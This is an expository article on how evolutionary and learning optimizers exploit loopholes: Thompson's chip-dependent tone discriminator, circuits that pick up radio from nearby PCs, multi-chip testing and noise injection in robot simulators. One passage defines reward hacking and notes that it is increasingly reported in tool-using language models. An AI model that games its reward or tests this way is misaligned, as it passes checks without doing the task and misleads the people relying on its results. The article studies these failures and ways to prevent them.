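# Domain randomization and the robustness methods of evolved hardware: what each prevents an optimizer from exploiting

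## Why optimized designs depend on details nobody meant them to use

Domain randomization trains a robot's control program across many simulated worlds whose physical properties (friction, masses, lighting, motor delays) vary at random, in the hope that a program that copes with all of them will also cope with the real world. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex used artificial evolution to design electronic circuits and robot controllers, and the results sometimes depended on the exact conditions in which they had evolved. In both cases, the optimizer improves a score that comes from tests under particular conditions, so the winning design can depend on anything that held during those tests.

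### Search by score

An evolutionary algorithm is loosely modeled on biological evolution. *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues) describes a common form, the genetic algorithm. A computer holds a population of candidate designs, each a string of numbers that is usually random at the start. It tests every candidate and gives it a score, called its fitness. It then builds the next generation from the existing strings, favoring the fitter ones, by changing occasional numbers (mutation) and swapping stretches between two strings (crossover). The researcher states the goal only through the fitness function, the formula that produces the score. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a legged robot whose fitness is the distance it walks before it falls.

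In reinforcement learning, an agent receives a number called the reward after each action. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns what it senses into actions, so that the agent collects more reward in later attempts. People who evolve robots call a policy a controller. Reward serves the same purpose as fitness in evolution.

The two methods generate new attempts differently, but both keep whatever raises the test score. Neither includes a check on how a design got that score.

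Some notation makes the consequence easier to state. Write J(design, condition) for the score that a design earns on average under one condition, where a condition is a single setting for the test: one chip at one temperature, say, or one set of values for the friction and masses in a simulator. The notation comes from Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, where the design is a policy with adjustable parameters θ and the condition is a list ξ of physical parameters. They define the score as the expected discounted return:

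J(θ, ξ) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count less, and E is the average over everything random in the run. For an evolved circuit, J is the fitness averaged over measurement noise.

Suppose every test takes place under one condition, c₀. The optimizer then searches for the design with the highest score, J(design, c₀). The engineer wants J(design, c) to be high under every condition c that the finished product will meet, but the search uses only the scores at c₀. For example, imagine that circuit A scores 0.95 on any chip of its type, while circuit B scores 0.97 on the laboratory chip and 0.30 on all others. Selection on the laboratory chip favors B. Its extra 0.02 comes from a loophole, a way to score well by relying on something the designers did not intend the design to use.

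Often c₀ is a simulation rather than a physical condition. Trials on real robots are slow and usually need constant supervision, so engineers tend to run them in a simulator, a program that computes what the robot and its surroundings would do. Bird and colleagues point out that the programmer has to specify how each stimulus changes each sensor, and includes only the aspects of the world that seem relevant because the computation would otherwise become intractable. The reality gap is the difference between the simulator and the world that makes behavior learned in the simulator fail in the world. Muratore and colleagues attribute it to missing physical phenomena, inaccurate parameter estimates, and the discrete time steps that simulators use to approximate continuous motion.

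### The tone discriminator

This kind of trouble can arise without a simulator. In 1996 Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex presented the first circuit to evolve directly on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic and wiring a computer can change by writing to the chip's memory. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* used intrinsic evolution, in which every candidate circuit ran on the physical chip. A human designer has to forbid most of what silicon can do, for example by making all parts wait for a common clock, because otherwise nobody could work out the circuit's behavior on paper. Thompson wanted to see what a search could do without those restrictions.

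Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of a Xilinx XC6216, a chip with an array of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute a simple logical function of signals from its four neighbors and route signals across itself. Evolution acted on a string of 1,800 bits that set the functions and connections of all hundred cells. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one, holding its output at 5 volts for one tone and at 0 volts for the other. Thompson did not allow a clock, or a resistor and capacitor to time the input against, because either would have made the task trivial. A cell passes a signal on within a few nanoseconds, while the periods of the two tones are around five orders of magnitude longer.

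The population held 50 circuits. The fittest went into the next generation unchanged, and the other 49 came from parents that the algorithm chose by rank, with 2.7 mutations each on average. A test consisted of ten half-second bursts, five of each tone in random order, while an analog integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

| k₁ × (sum of the readings at 1 kHz) − k₂ × (sum of the readings at 10 kHz) |

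so that a circuit scored well if its average output differed strongly between the tones.

Thompson chose the constants k₁ and k₂ so that circuits would earn no fitness for merely connecting their input to their output. Such a circuit should score zero, since a square wave has the same average voltage at either frequency. But the integrator responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so with both constants set to 1, these useless circuits earned enough fitness to become what Thompson called an "inescapable local optimum," a design that no small change improves. He measured the effect and set the constants about 0.7 percent apart to cancel it. He had already abandoned an earlier scoring method, which registered only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Experiments with it failed, and Thompson stressed that the score has to register very small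 improvements for evolution to make progress.

The run took two to three weeks. The best of the initial random circuits produced a constant 5 volts whatever its input, and scored slightly above zero only because of noise. After 220 generations, the best circuit was still mostly copying its input. Later circuits produced waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer." These circuits used the cells' logic gates as what they physically are, groups of transistors with high amplification. The last stray spikes disappeared at around generation 4,100. By generation 5,000, from which Thompson took his final circuit, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts with no perceptible delay.

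He then tried to find out which cells the circuit needed. Tracing every path by which a cell could affect the output left about half of the cells and wires. Next he clamped cells one at a time, fixing each cell's output at a constant value, and kept the clamps that did no harm. This left a working core of 32 cells, some of which had no connected path to the output. Clamping most of these unconnected cells caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but clamping one of them degraded the circuit severely, even though the result of its function was not routed anywhere. These cells must have affected their neighbors by some route other than the normal wiring, and Thompson suggested the power supply lines or electromagnetic coupling. How the circuit kept time is also not fully clear. According to Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (2002), it relied on a subtle analog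 property, possibly parasitic capacitance, which is the small, unintended capacitance of wires and transistors.

The circuit was sensitive to temperature, as expected of a circuit that keeps time in this way. During evolution the chip's case stayed within about 5 degrees of 31°C. At that temperature the output was a steady 5 volts for frequencies above 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 volts for those below 1.6 kHz, which left a comfortable margin around the 10 kHz and 1 kHz tones. Thompson then warmed the chip to 43.0°C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening the laboratory windows. Both changes shifted the frequencies at which the output switched. In the heat, the output fell briefly to 0 volts during the 10 kHz tone. In the cold, it jumped briefly to 5 volts during the 1 kHz tone. Thompson thought nobody could reasonably expect more of the circuit, since it worked perfectly over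 the ten-degree range in which it had evolved.

He also loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The circuit that had been fittest lost roughly 7 percent of its score. Another member of the population came within 0.1 percent of perfect fitness there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When he moved this new population back, the fittest circuit again lost some of its score, while another one performed perfectly.

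These losses are modest. Thompson expected larger ones on a second chip, since propagation delays and capacitances vary from chip to chip, but the paper does not report testing this. In a later trial on another chip of the same model, the circuit did perform worse. As a remedy, he proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips at once, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

A circuit evolved on newer hardware failed more drastically. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved an oscillator on a modern, inexpensive FPGA and loaded it onto three others of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at a completely different frequency. On the original chip, heating to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to 0 volts. After refrigeration at 7°C, the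 circuit produced nothing for several minutes, until the chip had warmed up. The chips themselves also differ, since a simple oscillator that Whitley and colleagues designed by hand ran at 9.37 to 9.91 MHz across four of them, a spread of nearly 6 percent. The evolved circuit clearly depended on its individual chip, but one circuit is weak evidence for how common such failures are, and this one was unsteady even on its original chip, where its frequency missed the target by as much as 100 Hz.

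### The evolved radio

Thompson's circuit depended on the chip and its temperature. Bird and Layzell describe circuits that depended on other equipment in the room. Layzell wanted to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator from ten transistors and no capacitors, using a board of programmable switches that could connect the transistors in any combination. Randomly connected transistors almost never oscillate, so a score that rewarded only oscillation would have given the search almost no guidance at the start. Layzell therefore also rewarded the amplitude of the output, even when it was noise.

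Ten of the 20 runs produced oscillators within 1 percent of the target. Some circuits had high fitness but did not oscillate stably. An oscilloscope showed weak signals of 10 to 50 millivolts whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. Apparently these circuits were amplifying radio signals from nearby PCs, and the signals held steady long enough to score well because each measurement lasted only two milliseconds. The circuit board's printed tracks served as an aerial, and an open switch provided the very high input impedance that a receiver needs.

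Layzell's fitness function gave no credit for frequencies below 60 Hz, so that circuits could not score by picking up the 50 Hz hum of the British mains. He had not anticipated that they could pick up signals from nearby computers. Other circuits on the same board stopped working when someone unplugged the oscilloscope, which had been providing a path to ground, or a soldering iron on a neighboring workbench. Unplugging the soldering iron had this effect despite good laboratory power supplies and extensive filtering.

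Bird and Layzell also regard the radio as an achievement. No simulator could have produced it, because nobody would have thought to program in the radio waves. They accept that such circuits do not always work elsewhere, and note that constraining the search would make the results easier to understand but would lose whatever advantages unconventional designs may have. Thompson saw a similar trade-off. He thought it reasonable to claim that his circuit used much less silicon than a human designer would need for the same job, and he wanted to keep that efficiency while removing its dependence on one piece of hardware.

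### Three kinds of loophole

The word "loophole" covers several things here, and they call for different remedies.

A *physical loophole* relies on real physics peculiar to the test conditions, such as the delays in one patch of silicon or the electrical noise from a soldering iron. The score is accurate under those conditions, and J(design, c₀) was high for Thompson's circuit because it really did tell the tones apart. J falls when the conditions change because the physics the design relies on is then absent or different. Thompson did intend evolution to use the physics of silicon, but not physics peculiar to one corner of one chip.

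A *simulator loophole* depends on an error in the simulator. J(design, c₀) is high, but c₀ is a simulated condition, and the effect that produces the score doesn't occur in any real condition. Muratore and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which simulated agents gained an unexpected advantage by learning to exploit the physics engine, the part of the program that computes how bodies move and collide. This matters little if the agents never leave the simulator, but if a policy meant for a real robot learns such an exploit, that part of its skill is worthless. The reality gap can also cause failures when the optimizer exploits nothing. Simulators often underestimate friction, for example, so a policy trained in one may send commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

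A *score loophole* rests on a flaw in the score or in how it is measured. J is high although the design does not do the task, and it may stay high under every condition. The circuits that copied their input in Thompson's early runs are an example, because an error in the integrator gave them undeserved credit. A plain connection behaves the same way on any chip, so testing on ten chips instead of one would presumably have given the same result, as long as the same integrator did the measuring. The oscillator of Whitley and colleagues depended on one chip, but it also exploited a score loophole. Its fitness depended only on the number of pulses in one second, so a circuit could reach the target with irregularly spaced pulses, and the evolved one did.

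Recent machine learning research calls the exploitation of score loopholes "reward hacking" or "specification gaming." The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task. In one of its examples, a drone rewarded for radio coverage hovers near users while its battery drains dangerously. The textbook lists simulator bugs as a separate failure. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) emphasizes the reward signal and the evaluation mechanism, such as the program that runs the tests, and notes that reports of reward hacking increasingly concern language models that use software tools.

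Lehman and colleagues, who collected anecdotes from researchers in digital evolution, distinguish misspecified fitness functions from cases in which evolution exploited bugs in software or hardware. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes much the same distinction, between a flawed reward signal and an environment with too few constraints, because fixing the first usually requires changing the reward and fixing the second usually requires changing the environment. Separating real environments from simulated ones is also useful, because testing a circuit on a second chip can reveal that it depends on the first, but no number of simulated tests can reveal an error common to every simulated condition.

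None of these distinctions is sharp. *AI Finds A Way* calls its own boundary fuzzy because reward and environment together specify the task, and the evolved radio falls on both sides. The radio needed computers nearby, which makes it a physical loophole. It also depended on a score that rewarded amplitude from any source and a measurement too short to show that the frequency was wandering. Moving the PCs to another room would have silenced this receiver, but the score would still have rewarded noise.

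## Testing each circuit on several chips and in several conditions

A physical loophole raises a circuit's fitness only while every test takes place under the conditions the loophole depends on. Thompson therefore proposed leaving the search as free as before but changing the test, so that a circuit had to work on many chips and in many conditions to earn a high fitness. In the notation J(design, condition), the search would rank designs by some combination of J(design, c₁), …, J(design, cₙ) instead of by J(design, c₀).

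### The procedure

A computer evaluates each candidate by writing its configuration to n chips of the same model, each kept in different conditions. For example, one chip might be hot with a low supply voltage and another cold with a high one. All the chips receive the test signals, and the computer scores each chip's output separately. It then combines the n scores into a single fitness value, and the evolutionary algorithm selects and mutates as usual.

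Thompson's 1996 plan called for about ten chips, taken from separate manufacturing batches to make them as different as possible. Peltier heat pumps, which use an electric current to move heat from one side of a plate to the other, would keep them at different temperatures, and the chips' supply voltages would cover the permissible range. The chips would work in parallel, so ten tests would take no longer than one. Each evaluation in the original run took five seconds, so 5,000 generations of 50 circuits come to about 14 days. Running the ten tests in sequence would have extended that to almost five months.

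Thompson was optimistic because the original circuit had worked at every temperature that occurred during its evolution, although the fitness function contained no term for temperature, and because the population had adapted easily to a new region of the chip. He admitted that no apparatus could present every combination of conditions, but he saw good reason to think that evolution could produce general circuits more easily than specialized ones.

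The plan did not specify a formula for combining the scores, and different formulas can rank the same circuits differently. Suppose circuit C scores 1.00 on three chips and 0.76 on a fourth, while circuit D scores 0.93 on all four. Ranking by the average favors C, at 0.94, while ranking by the lowest score favors D. If the product has to work on every chip, the lowest score is the better guide. However, a mutation that improves the circuit on three chips but not on the worst one does not raise the lowest score, and Thompson had already found that evolution needs a score that reflects very small improvements.

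### The Evolvatron

Two years later, in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson presented an apparatus for such tests, which he named the Evolvatron. Gordon and Bentley describe the experiment secondhand in *On Evolvable Hardware*, a review of the field.

Thompson first specified an operational envelope, the set of devices, temperatures, supply voltages and other conditions in which the circuit must work. Gordon and Bentley list seven parameters that affected the original tone discriminator: temperature, power supply, variations in fabrication, packaging, electronic surroundings, the load on the output, and the circuit's position on the FPGA. Thompson then evolved the final population of the original run further on five FPGAs kept at the limits of the envelope.

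Testing only at the limits reduces the number of tests. If a circuit's performance falls off steadily toward both ends of a temperature range and it works at both ends, it also works in between. But these tests would miss a weak spot in the middle of the range. The number of extreme combinations also grows quickly with the number of parameters. With only two settings for each of the seven parameters, there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and five chips cover at most five of them at a time.

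According to Gordon and Bentley, "a level of robustness" evolved in four out of five cases. They do not say whether a case is a chip or a run, or how robust a circuit had to be to count as a success. They conclude that the evolutionary algorithm and the chip's architecture favored circuits that generalize. Five cases are weak evidence for this, because even if each were an independent trial with a 50 percent chance of success, four or more would succeed about 19 percent of the time.

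Varied tests failed, unlike in Thompson's experiment, when Miller and Thomson tried to evolve a circuit that multiplies three-bit numbers. They scored each candidate on only some of the possible inputs, and never got a general multiplier, even when they drew new random inputs for every generation. Imamura, Foster and Krings later pointed out that such functions are especially difficult because every test case carries the same amount of relevant information. A circuit can get 5 × 6 right without any mechanism that helps with 3 × 7. Chips of the same model, however, have almost everything in common, so a mechanism that works on several of them has a fair chance of working on the next.

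### The arithmetic of a few chips

Suppose a circuit uses a shortcut that works on a fraction q of all chips of the same model. If the engineer picks n of these chips independently, the shortcut works on all n with probability qⁿ.

| Share of chips on which the shortcut works | Chance of passing 5 chips | Chance of passing 10 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 17% | 3% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |

Testing on ten chips is therefore likely to catch a shortcut that fails on three chips in ten, but likely to miss one that fails on one in twenty. For a 95 percent chance of catching the shortcut, the engineer needs nine chips in the first case and 59 in the second. The rarer failure may not matter to a manufacturer that tests every unit before sale and could discard one chip in twenty, but it would matter to a laboratory that sends a single circuit into space.

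These figures describe one shortcut, but a search tries many. Thompson's original run involved about 250,000 evaluations. If a search finds 100 shortcuts that each work on 70 percent of chips, independently of one another, the chance that at least one passes on all ten chips is 94 percent. That figure is only an illustration, because most candidates are slightly altered copies of earlier ones, so their shortcuts would not be independent. Still, a test strict enough for a single finished design may be too weak for a search that keeps whatever passes.

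The chips may not be independent either. Ten chips from one batch may share the feature a shortcut relies on, in which case testing all ten reveals little more than testing one. Thompson insisted on separate batches, which addresses this problem.

### The circuit that used a clock

Thompson and Layzell (2000), in *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronics Design*, returned to the tone discriminator, this time adding a 6 MHz clock signal that the evolving circuit could use or ignore. *Evolution of Robustness in an Electronic Design* (Silva and Floriano, 2009), a set of student slides from the University of São Paulo, outlines the procedure. Mutation could change whether each of the hundred cells waited for the clock or responded immediately. The algorithm worked on a single circuit instead of a population. It made three random changes to the switches that route signals in the circuit's cells,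 tested the result on four FPGAs at once, and undid the changes if the fitness had fallen. A human observer decided when to stop.

Silva and Floriano give the score of a circuit on chip c as

E_c = (1/2T) × | (sum of readings at 1 kHz) − (sum of readings at 10 kHz) | − P_c

and the fitness as the lowest of the four scores:

F = min(E₁, E₂, E₃, E₄)

T is the number of test tones, and the readings presumably come from an integrator, as in 1996. P_c penalizes an output that keeps changing while the input tone stays the same. It appears to leave one change per tone unpenalized, which a circuit needs when a new tone begins. The original fitness function had no such term, so a circuit could earn most of the available score while its output flickered.

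The formula takes the absolute value of the difference separately for each chip, so either tone may produce the high output on any given chip. A circuit that gave a high output for 1 kHz on one chip and for 10 kHz on another would lose no fitness, although it would be useless as a product. Such a circuit is improbable, but if one did arise, adding a fifth chip would not expose it, because the formula does not penalize inconsistency between chips.

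The final circuit used the clock. Silva and Floriano report that it worked almost perfectly and withstood changes in temperature, but give no temperature range. Neither they nor Gordon and Bentley report how it performed on chips outside the test set, which would be the most direct measure of whether the method had worked. Their best evidence is indirect. Gordon and Bentley write that when the program PSpice simulated the design as digital logic, it behaved exactly like the real circuit.

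A digital simulator represents each gate by a logical function and a delay. It leaves out stray coupling between neighboring cells and the quirks of an individual chip, so a circuit that needs either should fail in it. The 1996 tone discriminator did fail in a digital simulation, even after extensive variation of the delays and stray capacitances. The 2000 circuit worked in simulation, which suggests that it did not depend on such effects.

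The varied tests probably explain why the circuit came to use the clock. How long a gate's output takes to settle at 0 or 5 volts depends on the chip, its temperature and its supply voltage. Without a clock, a circuit has only these delays to time the tones against, so its timing varies with all three. An external clock gives it a time reference that doesn't depend on the chip. At 6 MHz, the clock ticks about 3,000 times during the high half of a 1 kHz wave and about 300 times during that of a 10 kHz wave. The ticks are about 167 nanoseconds apart and a cell responds in less than 5 nanoseconds, so signals can pass through several cells and settle before the next tick, even on a slow chip.

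Because the fitness was the lowest of four scores, a circuit that relied on gate delays would have lost fitness on whichever chip drifted furthest. Mutations that tied the timing to the clock would have helped, even though the fitness function did not include the clock.

Human designers get the same protection by following rules. They treat gates as perfect logic elements, and the manufacturer guarantees that the chip will behave that way if they keep within the manufacturer's limits on timing and operating conditions. Gordon and Bentley point out that nothing in the experiment enforced these rules, yet the search arrived at a digital design. The design was unusual in that its simulated waveforms contained many transient signals. Thompson hypothesized that evolution can find robust digital circuits that human design methods would never reach. Silva and Floriano add that nobody can explain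 exactly why the circuit works. The successful simulation doesn't contradict this, since a program can reproduce a circuit's behavior without making the circuit easier to understand.

It is harder to determine how much of the robustness came from the four chips and how much from the clock. The 1998 experiment began with a population evolved without a clock and still achieved some robustness, so varied tests appear to help on their own. But a clocked circuit might have turned out digital even if it had evolved on a single chip. A control run with the clock and one chip would help separate the two effects.

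### Evolved circuits on modern chips

Research on such FPGA circuits depended on the Xilinx XC6200 series, for which Xilinx had published the function of every configuration bit. According to Whitley and colleagues, Xilinx discontinued the series and FPGA makers switched to undocumented, encrypted formats, which made it nearly impossible to evolve configurations bit by bit. Whitley's team could resume the work in 2021 because engineers had reverse-engineered the format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.

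Their handmade oscillator passes a signal around a ring of 96 logic blocks, so its frequency depends directly on how fast the blocks respond. The frequency varied by nearly 6 percent across four chips. The fastest and slowest chips differed by 547 kHz, while two of the chips were only 35 kHz apart.

Such a spread would have had little effect on Thompson's tone discriminator, because the frequencies it had to tell apart were widely separated. The oscillator that Whitley and colleagues evolved was far more sensitive. It produced a signal on only one other chip, where it ran at about 30 kHz, give or take 5 kHz, with a stronger output. A uniform 6 percent change in speed cannot explain these results. The circuit must have relied on finer differences between the chips, or have been so close to not oscillating that small differences were enough to stop it.

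Heating made the circuit fail on the original chip, but the circuit resumed its usual behavior once the chip had cooled. The failure after refrigeration was also temporary.

Whitley and colleagues evolved the oscillator on one chip and tried the others only afterward. Their experiment therefore shows that the problem persists on modern hardware, but does not test Thompson's remedy. Their fitness function suggests that the remedy would need some preparation. It was

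fitness = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target frequency and n the number of pulses that the counter registers in one second. An error of 1 Hz earns a fitness of 1, an error of 4 Hz earns 0.25, and an error of 100 Hz earns 0.01. Suppose the target were 1,000 Hz, and the speed of an evolved oscillator varied between chips as much as that of the handmade one. Even if its frequencies lay evenly on either side of the target, it would miss by about 28 Hz on the fastest and slowest chips. If the lowest score counted, its fitness could not exceed about 0.035. Testing on several chips can reward a robust design only if the hardware makes one possible, and here that might require an external clock or a more tolerant target.

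Testing on more chips would also not have prevented the odd waveform that gave an acceptable pulse count. On an oscilloscope, the output stayed high nearly all the time and dipped at irregular intervals. The counter registered a pulse whenever the voltage rose through 2.0 volts, so it counted each recovery from a dip. Whitley and colleagues describe this waveform as upside down, and other runs produced the opposite pattern. They suspect that one second of counting may be too short to enforce a steady rhythm, or that the steep fitness formula is the cause. They also consider a physical explanation, that slow oscillators may be harder to evolve on densely packed chips.

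They also report that loading a configuration took about 3.5 seconds, and that they could not speed up the run by dividing the candidates among several chips, because scores from chips that behave differently are not comparable. Testing every candidate on every chip avoids this problem and makes the result more robust, but it does not make the search faster.

### Simulators, long runs and renewed evolution

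A simulator can also serve as one of the test conditions. Gordon and Bentley discuss the circuits that Koza and colleagues evolved in SPICE, an analog circuit simulator, at a fixed 27°C. SPICE permits extremely high currents, and the researchers could not build circuits that relied on them. Simulating each circuit at several temperatures would make the designs less dependent on 27°C but would not rule out these currents, because SPICE permits them at every temperature.

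Stoica and colleagues had the opposite problem, since circuits they evolved in hardware often failed in simulation. Their solution, mixtrinsic evolution, evaluates some circuits of each generation on a chip and others in a simulator. A lineage that survives for many generations is therefore likely to be tested in both. They also suggested rewarding circuits that behave differently in the two settings, to find designs that use physics missing from the simulator. Testing in both settings can therefore discourage or encourage the use of such physics, depending on how the experimenter combines the scores.

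Running time is also a condition, but evolutionary experiments usually cover only a short period because short tests keep the search fast. Even a simple circuit can run normally for a long time and then abruptly change its behavior because of its internal dynamics, without any change in temperature or supply voltage. Half-second tests on ten chips would be unlikely to reveal this. It may be more practical to save longer tests for the finished design, along with an analysis of how it could fail.

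Some environments vary too much for a single circuit. Tech Briefs, a technology magazine, describes a proposal for spacecraft electronics that might have to work below −220°C or above 470°C. Whenever a change in temperature degrades the circuit, evolution resumes and searches for a configuration that restores its function at the new temperature. Thompson's population needed 100 generations on a new region of its chip, which would take about seven hours at five seconds per circuit.

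A stored population might shorten the wait. Gordon and Bentley describe Layzell's finding that when a fault disables the best circuit in a population, another member sometimes still works because it carries remnants of an earlier, different design. But unlike using a robust circuit, renewed evolution requires the spacecraft to carry equipment for testing and scoring candidates, and to manage without the circuit while the search runs.

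## Adding noise during evaluation, and how noise itself is exploited

Testing every candidate on several chips requires the chips and equipment to heat and cool them. Noise injection is cheaper because the experimenter keeps one test setup, usually a simulator, and adds random disturbances while the test runs, such as a random number added to each sensor reading, a small error in each wheel's speed, or a random shift in the output of each logic gate. Robot learning researchers later added noise to the actions that a policy chooses.

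Noise lowers the average score of designs that need exact values. Suppose one controller scores 1.0 when its robot turns within 0.1 degrees of a right angle and 0.2 otherwise, while another steers by its sensors and scores 0.8 whatever the angle. In a simulator without noise, the first controller scores higher. If every turn has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 degree, the first controller turns accurately enough only about 8 percent of the time. Its average falls to 0.26, so the search selects the second.

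### The Khepera experiment

Researchers at Sussex had argued since 1992 that a simulation should contain noise, and that adding more noise than the real robot shows might help by blurring the simulator's errors. The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought programs that worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail completely on real ones. In 1995, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested these claims in *Noise and The Reality Gap* by evolving controllers at three levels of noise and loading them onto a real robot.

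The robot was a Khepera, a two-wheeled cylinder 5.8 cm across and 3 cm high. Its eight infrared sensors detect nearby objects and can also measure ambient light. The simulator computed the sensor readings from simple physics. For each infrared sensor, it traced ten rays across a half circle and added up their contributions:

I = Σ cos βᵢ × (a/dᵢ² + b)

Here dᵢ is the distance to the nearest object along ray i, and βᵢ is the angle at which the ray leaves the sensor. Jakobi and colleagues chose the constants a and b to fit measurements from the real robot. They also measured how much the real readings scattered to get a realistic noise level.

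In the first task, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible in a 50 cm square arena without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. The fitness was

F = V × (1 − √D)

where V is the total speed of the wheels over the trial. D is the size of the summed difference between left and right wheel speeds, so turns in opposite directions cancel out and a robot that always turns the same way loses fitness. In the second task, the robot started at one end of a larger arena and had to reach a 60-watt desk lamp at the other. Its fitness was 1 divided by the sum of its squared distances from the lamp at every time step.

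The controllers were small neural networks. Each evolutionary run tested 1,000 candidates and scored each one by its average over two 20-second trials from random starting orientations. A run took between 40 minutes and an hour on a workstation. The same trials on the real robot would have taken about 11 hours, not counting the time to return the robot to the start.

Jakobi and colleagues ran evolution five times for each task at each of three noise levels: no noise, the observed level, and noise with twice the observed standard deviation. They gave each of the 30 resulting controllers two scores out of 10, one for how well it behaved in simulation and one for how closely the real robot reproduced that behavior. The average scores were as follows.

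| Task | Noise in the simulator | Quality in simulation | Match with the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle avoidance | none | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Obstacle avoidance | observed | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Obstacle avoidance | double | 4.8 | 6.8 |
| Light seeking | none | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| Light seeking | observed | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Light seeking | double | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The observed noise level scored best in every comparison. The researchers assigned the scores subjectively, and each average covers only five controllers, so the smaller gaps mean little. Still, the match with reality was best at the observed level by more than a point in both tasks. Controllers from the noiseless simulator generally moved more erratically on the real robot, and those from the double-noise simulator moved less erratically or responded less.

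When nothing varies during evaluation, the search can exploit that regularity. One of the obstacle avoiders evolved without noise always turned through exactly 90 degrees, which took it around the simulated arena indefinitely and earned a high score. The real Khepera never turned through exactly 90 degrees, so it could not keep to that path. The network ignored obstacles on one side, and the robot eventually hit them.

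Noise also affected the search. Without it, evolution tended to produce hit-or-miss strategies that scored extremely well or extremely badly depending on where the robot started. With double noise, the same controller could get very different scores in two identical evaluations, so selection depended partly on luck. More trials per evaluation would have reduced this but lengthened the runs. Jakobi and colleagues thought it was probably a coincidence that the noise level that produced the best behavior in simulation also gave the best match with reality.

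### A controller that needed the noise

One light seeker evolved in the double-noise simulator behaved almost ideally in simulation but was useless on the real Khepera robot. The robot jittered from side to side, crept toward the lamp, and sometimes backed away into the rear wall.

The robot's network used two light sensors, one on each side, and each sensor drove the wheel on the opposite side. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors were barely lit. The network divided each input into bands, and at realistic noise levels the two readings never rose out of the lowest band at the same time, so the robot never got the signal to drive both wheels forward. In the double-noise simulator, random fluctuations occasionally lifted both readings out of that band at once, and the robot advanced.

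An invented example shows why doubling the noise can matter so much. Suppose both readings lie 2 units below the edge of the next band, and each sensor has independent, normally distributed noise. With a standard deviation of 1 unit, each reading crosses the edge in 2.3 percent of updates, and both cross together about once in 1,900 updates. With a standard deviation of 2 units, each crosses in 16 percent of updates, and both cross together about once in 40. The simulator updated the network ten times a second, so a 20-second trial would contain about five forward pushes at the higher noise level and usually none at the lower one.

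Only one of the five double-noise light seekers failed this way. The other four scored 6 or 7 for their match with the robot, and their average of 6.25 was above that of the noiseless group. The experiment shows that a search can come to rely on excess noise, but gives little evidence of how often it will. Jakobi and colleagues said their evidence that extra noise hides a simulator's errors was inconclusive.

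The controller could rely on the noise because every trial contained it at the same strength. Individual fluctuations were unpredictable, but a trial would almost always contain enough of them. In the notation J(design, condition), the strength of the noise is part of the condition, so doubling it still left the search with a single condition to adapt to, now one that did not exist in reality.

### Variation within a trial and between trials

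Noise that changes at every step differs from a property that changes only between trials. Suppose a robot must stop 10 cm from a wall, and its distance sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 cm.

If the simulator draws a new error for every reading, the controller can stand still and average the readings. The mean of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1 cm, so a controller that relies on this mean will do well.

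If the simulator draws one error at the start of each trial and adds it to every reading, averaging does not help. If a sensor reads 1 cm too high, the average of 100 readings will also be 1 cm too high. The controller must either tolerate the error or measure it. For example, it could touch the wall, note what the sensor reads at zero distance, and subtract that value from later readings. This calibration works only because the error stays constant throughout the trial.

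A controller tested only with noise that changes at every step may fail on a real sensor with a constant error, even if the simulated error was the right size. Jakobi and colleagues' Khepera simulator had this limitation. It changed the robot's starting orientation between trials and added noise at every step, but it did not model differences between individual sensors.

The strength of the noise can also vary between trials. If some trials had been nearly noiseless and others very noisy, the jittering light seeker would have scored badly in the nearly noiseless ones. Jakobi's later method, minimal simulations, relies on this kind of variation.

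### Noise that sensors share

Noise in real sensors can be correlated from one sensor to another. Meeden (1998), in *Bridging the gap between robot simulations and reality*, placed two light sensors an inch apart, gave each its own circuit board and battery, and recorded them for a minute. The correlation between their readings was 5 percent with a 75-watt bulb one foot away, 85 percent with the bulb at two feet, and 98 percent in a room with the shades drawn and the lights off. The usual simulation cannot reproduce this correlation because it draws a separate random number for each sensor.

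This would matter to a controller like the jittering light seeker. In the example above, if the two sensors fluctuated in unison, both readings would cross the edge together in 16 percent of updates instead of 2.5 percent, even though the noise on each sensor would be equally strong in both cases.

Meeden split the simulated noise into a part that all the sensors shared and a part that was independent for each sensor. She evolved Khepera controllers to keep the robot pointed at a lamp, using either this mixture or purely independent noise, with ten trials for each noise model. She then continued the evolution on the real robot. With 5 percent noise overall, the final score was 0.795 for the mixture and 0.763 for independent noise, a statistically significant difference. When the controllers were first transferred to the robot, the mixture's advantage was not significant. With 10 percent noise,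 the two models performed similarly.

Meeden concluded from earlier research that too much noise is better than too little, because a learning algorithm may exploit regularities that exist only in the simulator. The Khepera marks only partly support this. Double noise gave a better match than no noise in obstacle avoidance, but a slightly worse one in light seeking. In Meeden's own experiment, 5 percent noise gave better final scores than 10 percent under both models.

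### Circuits built from messy gates

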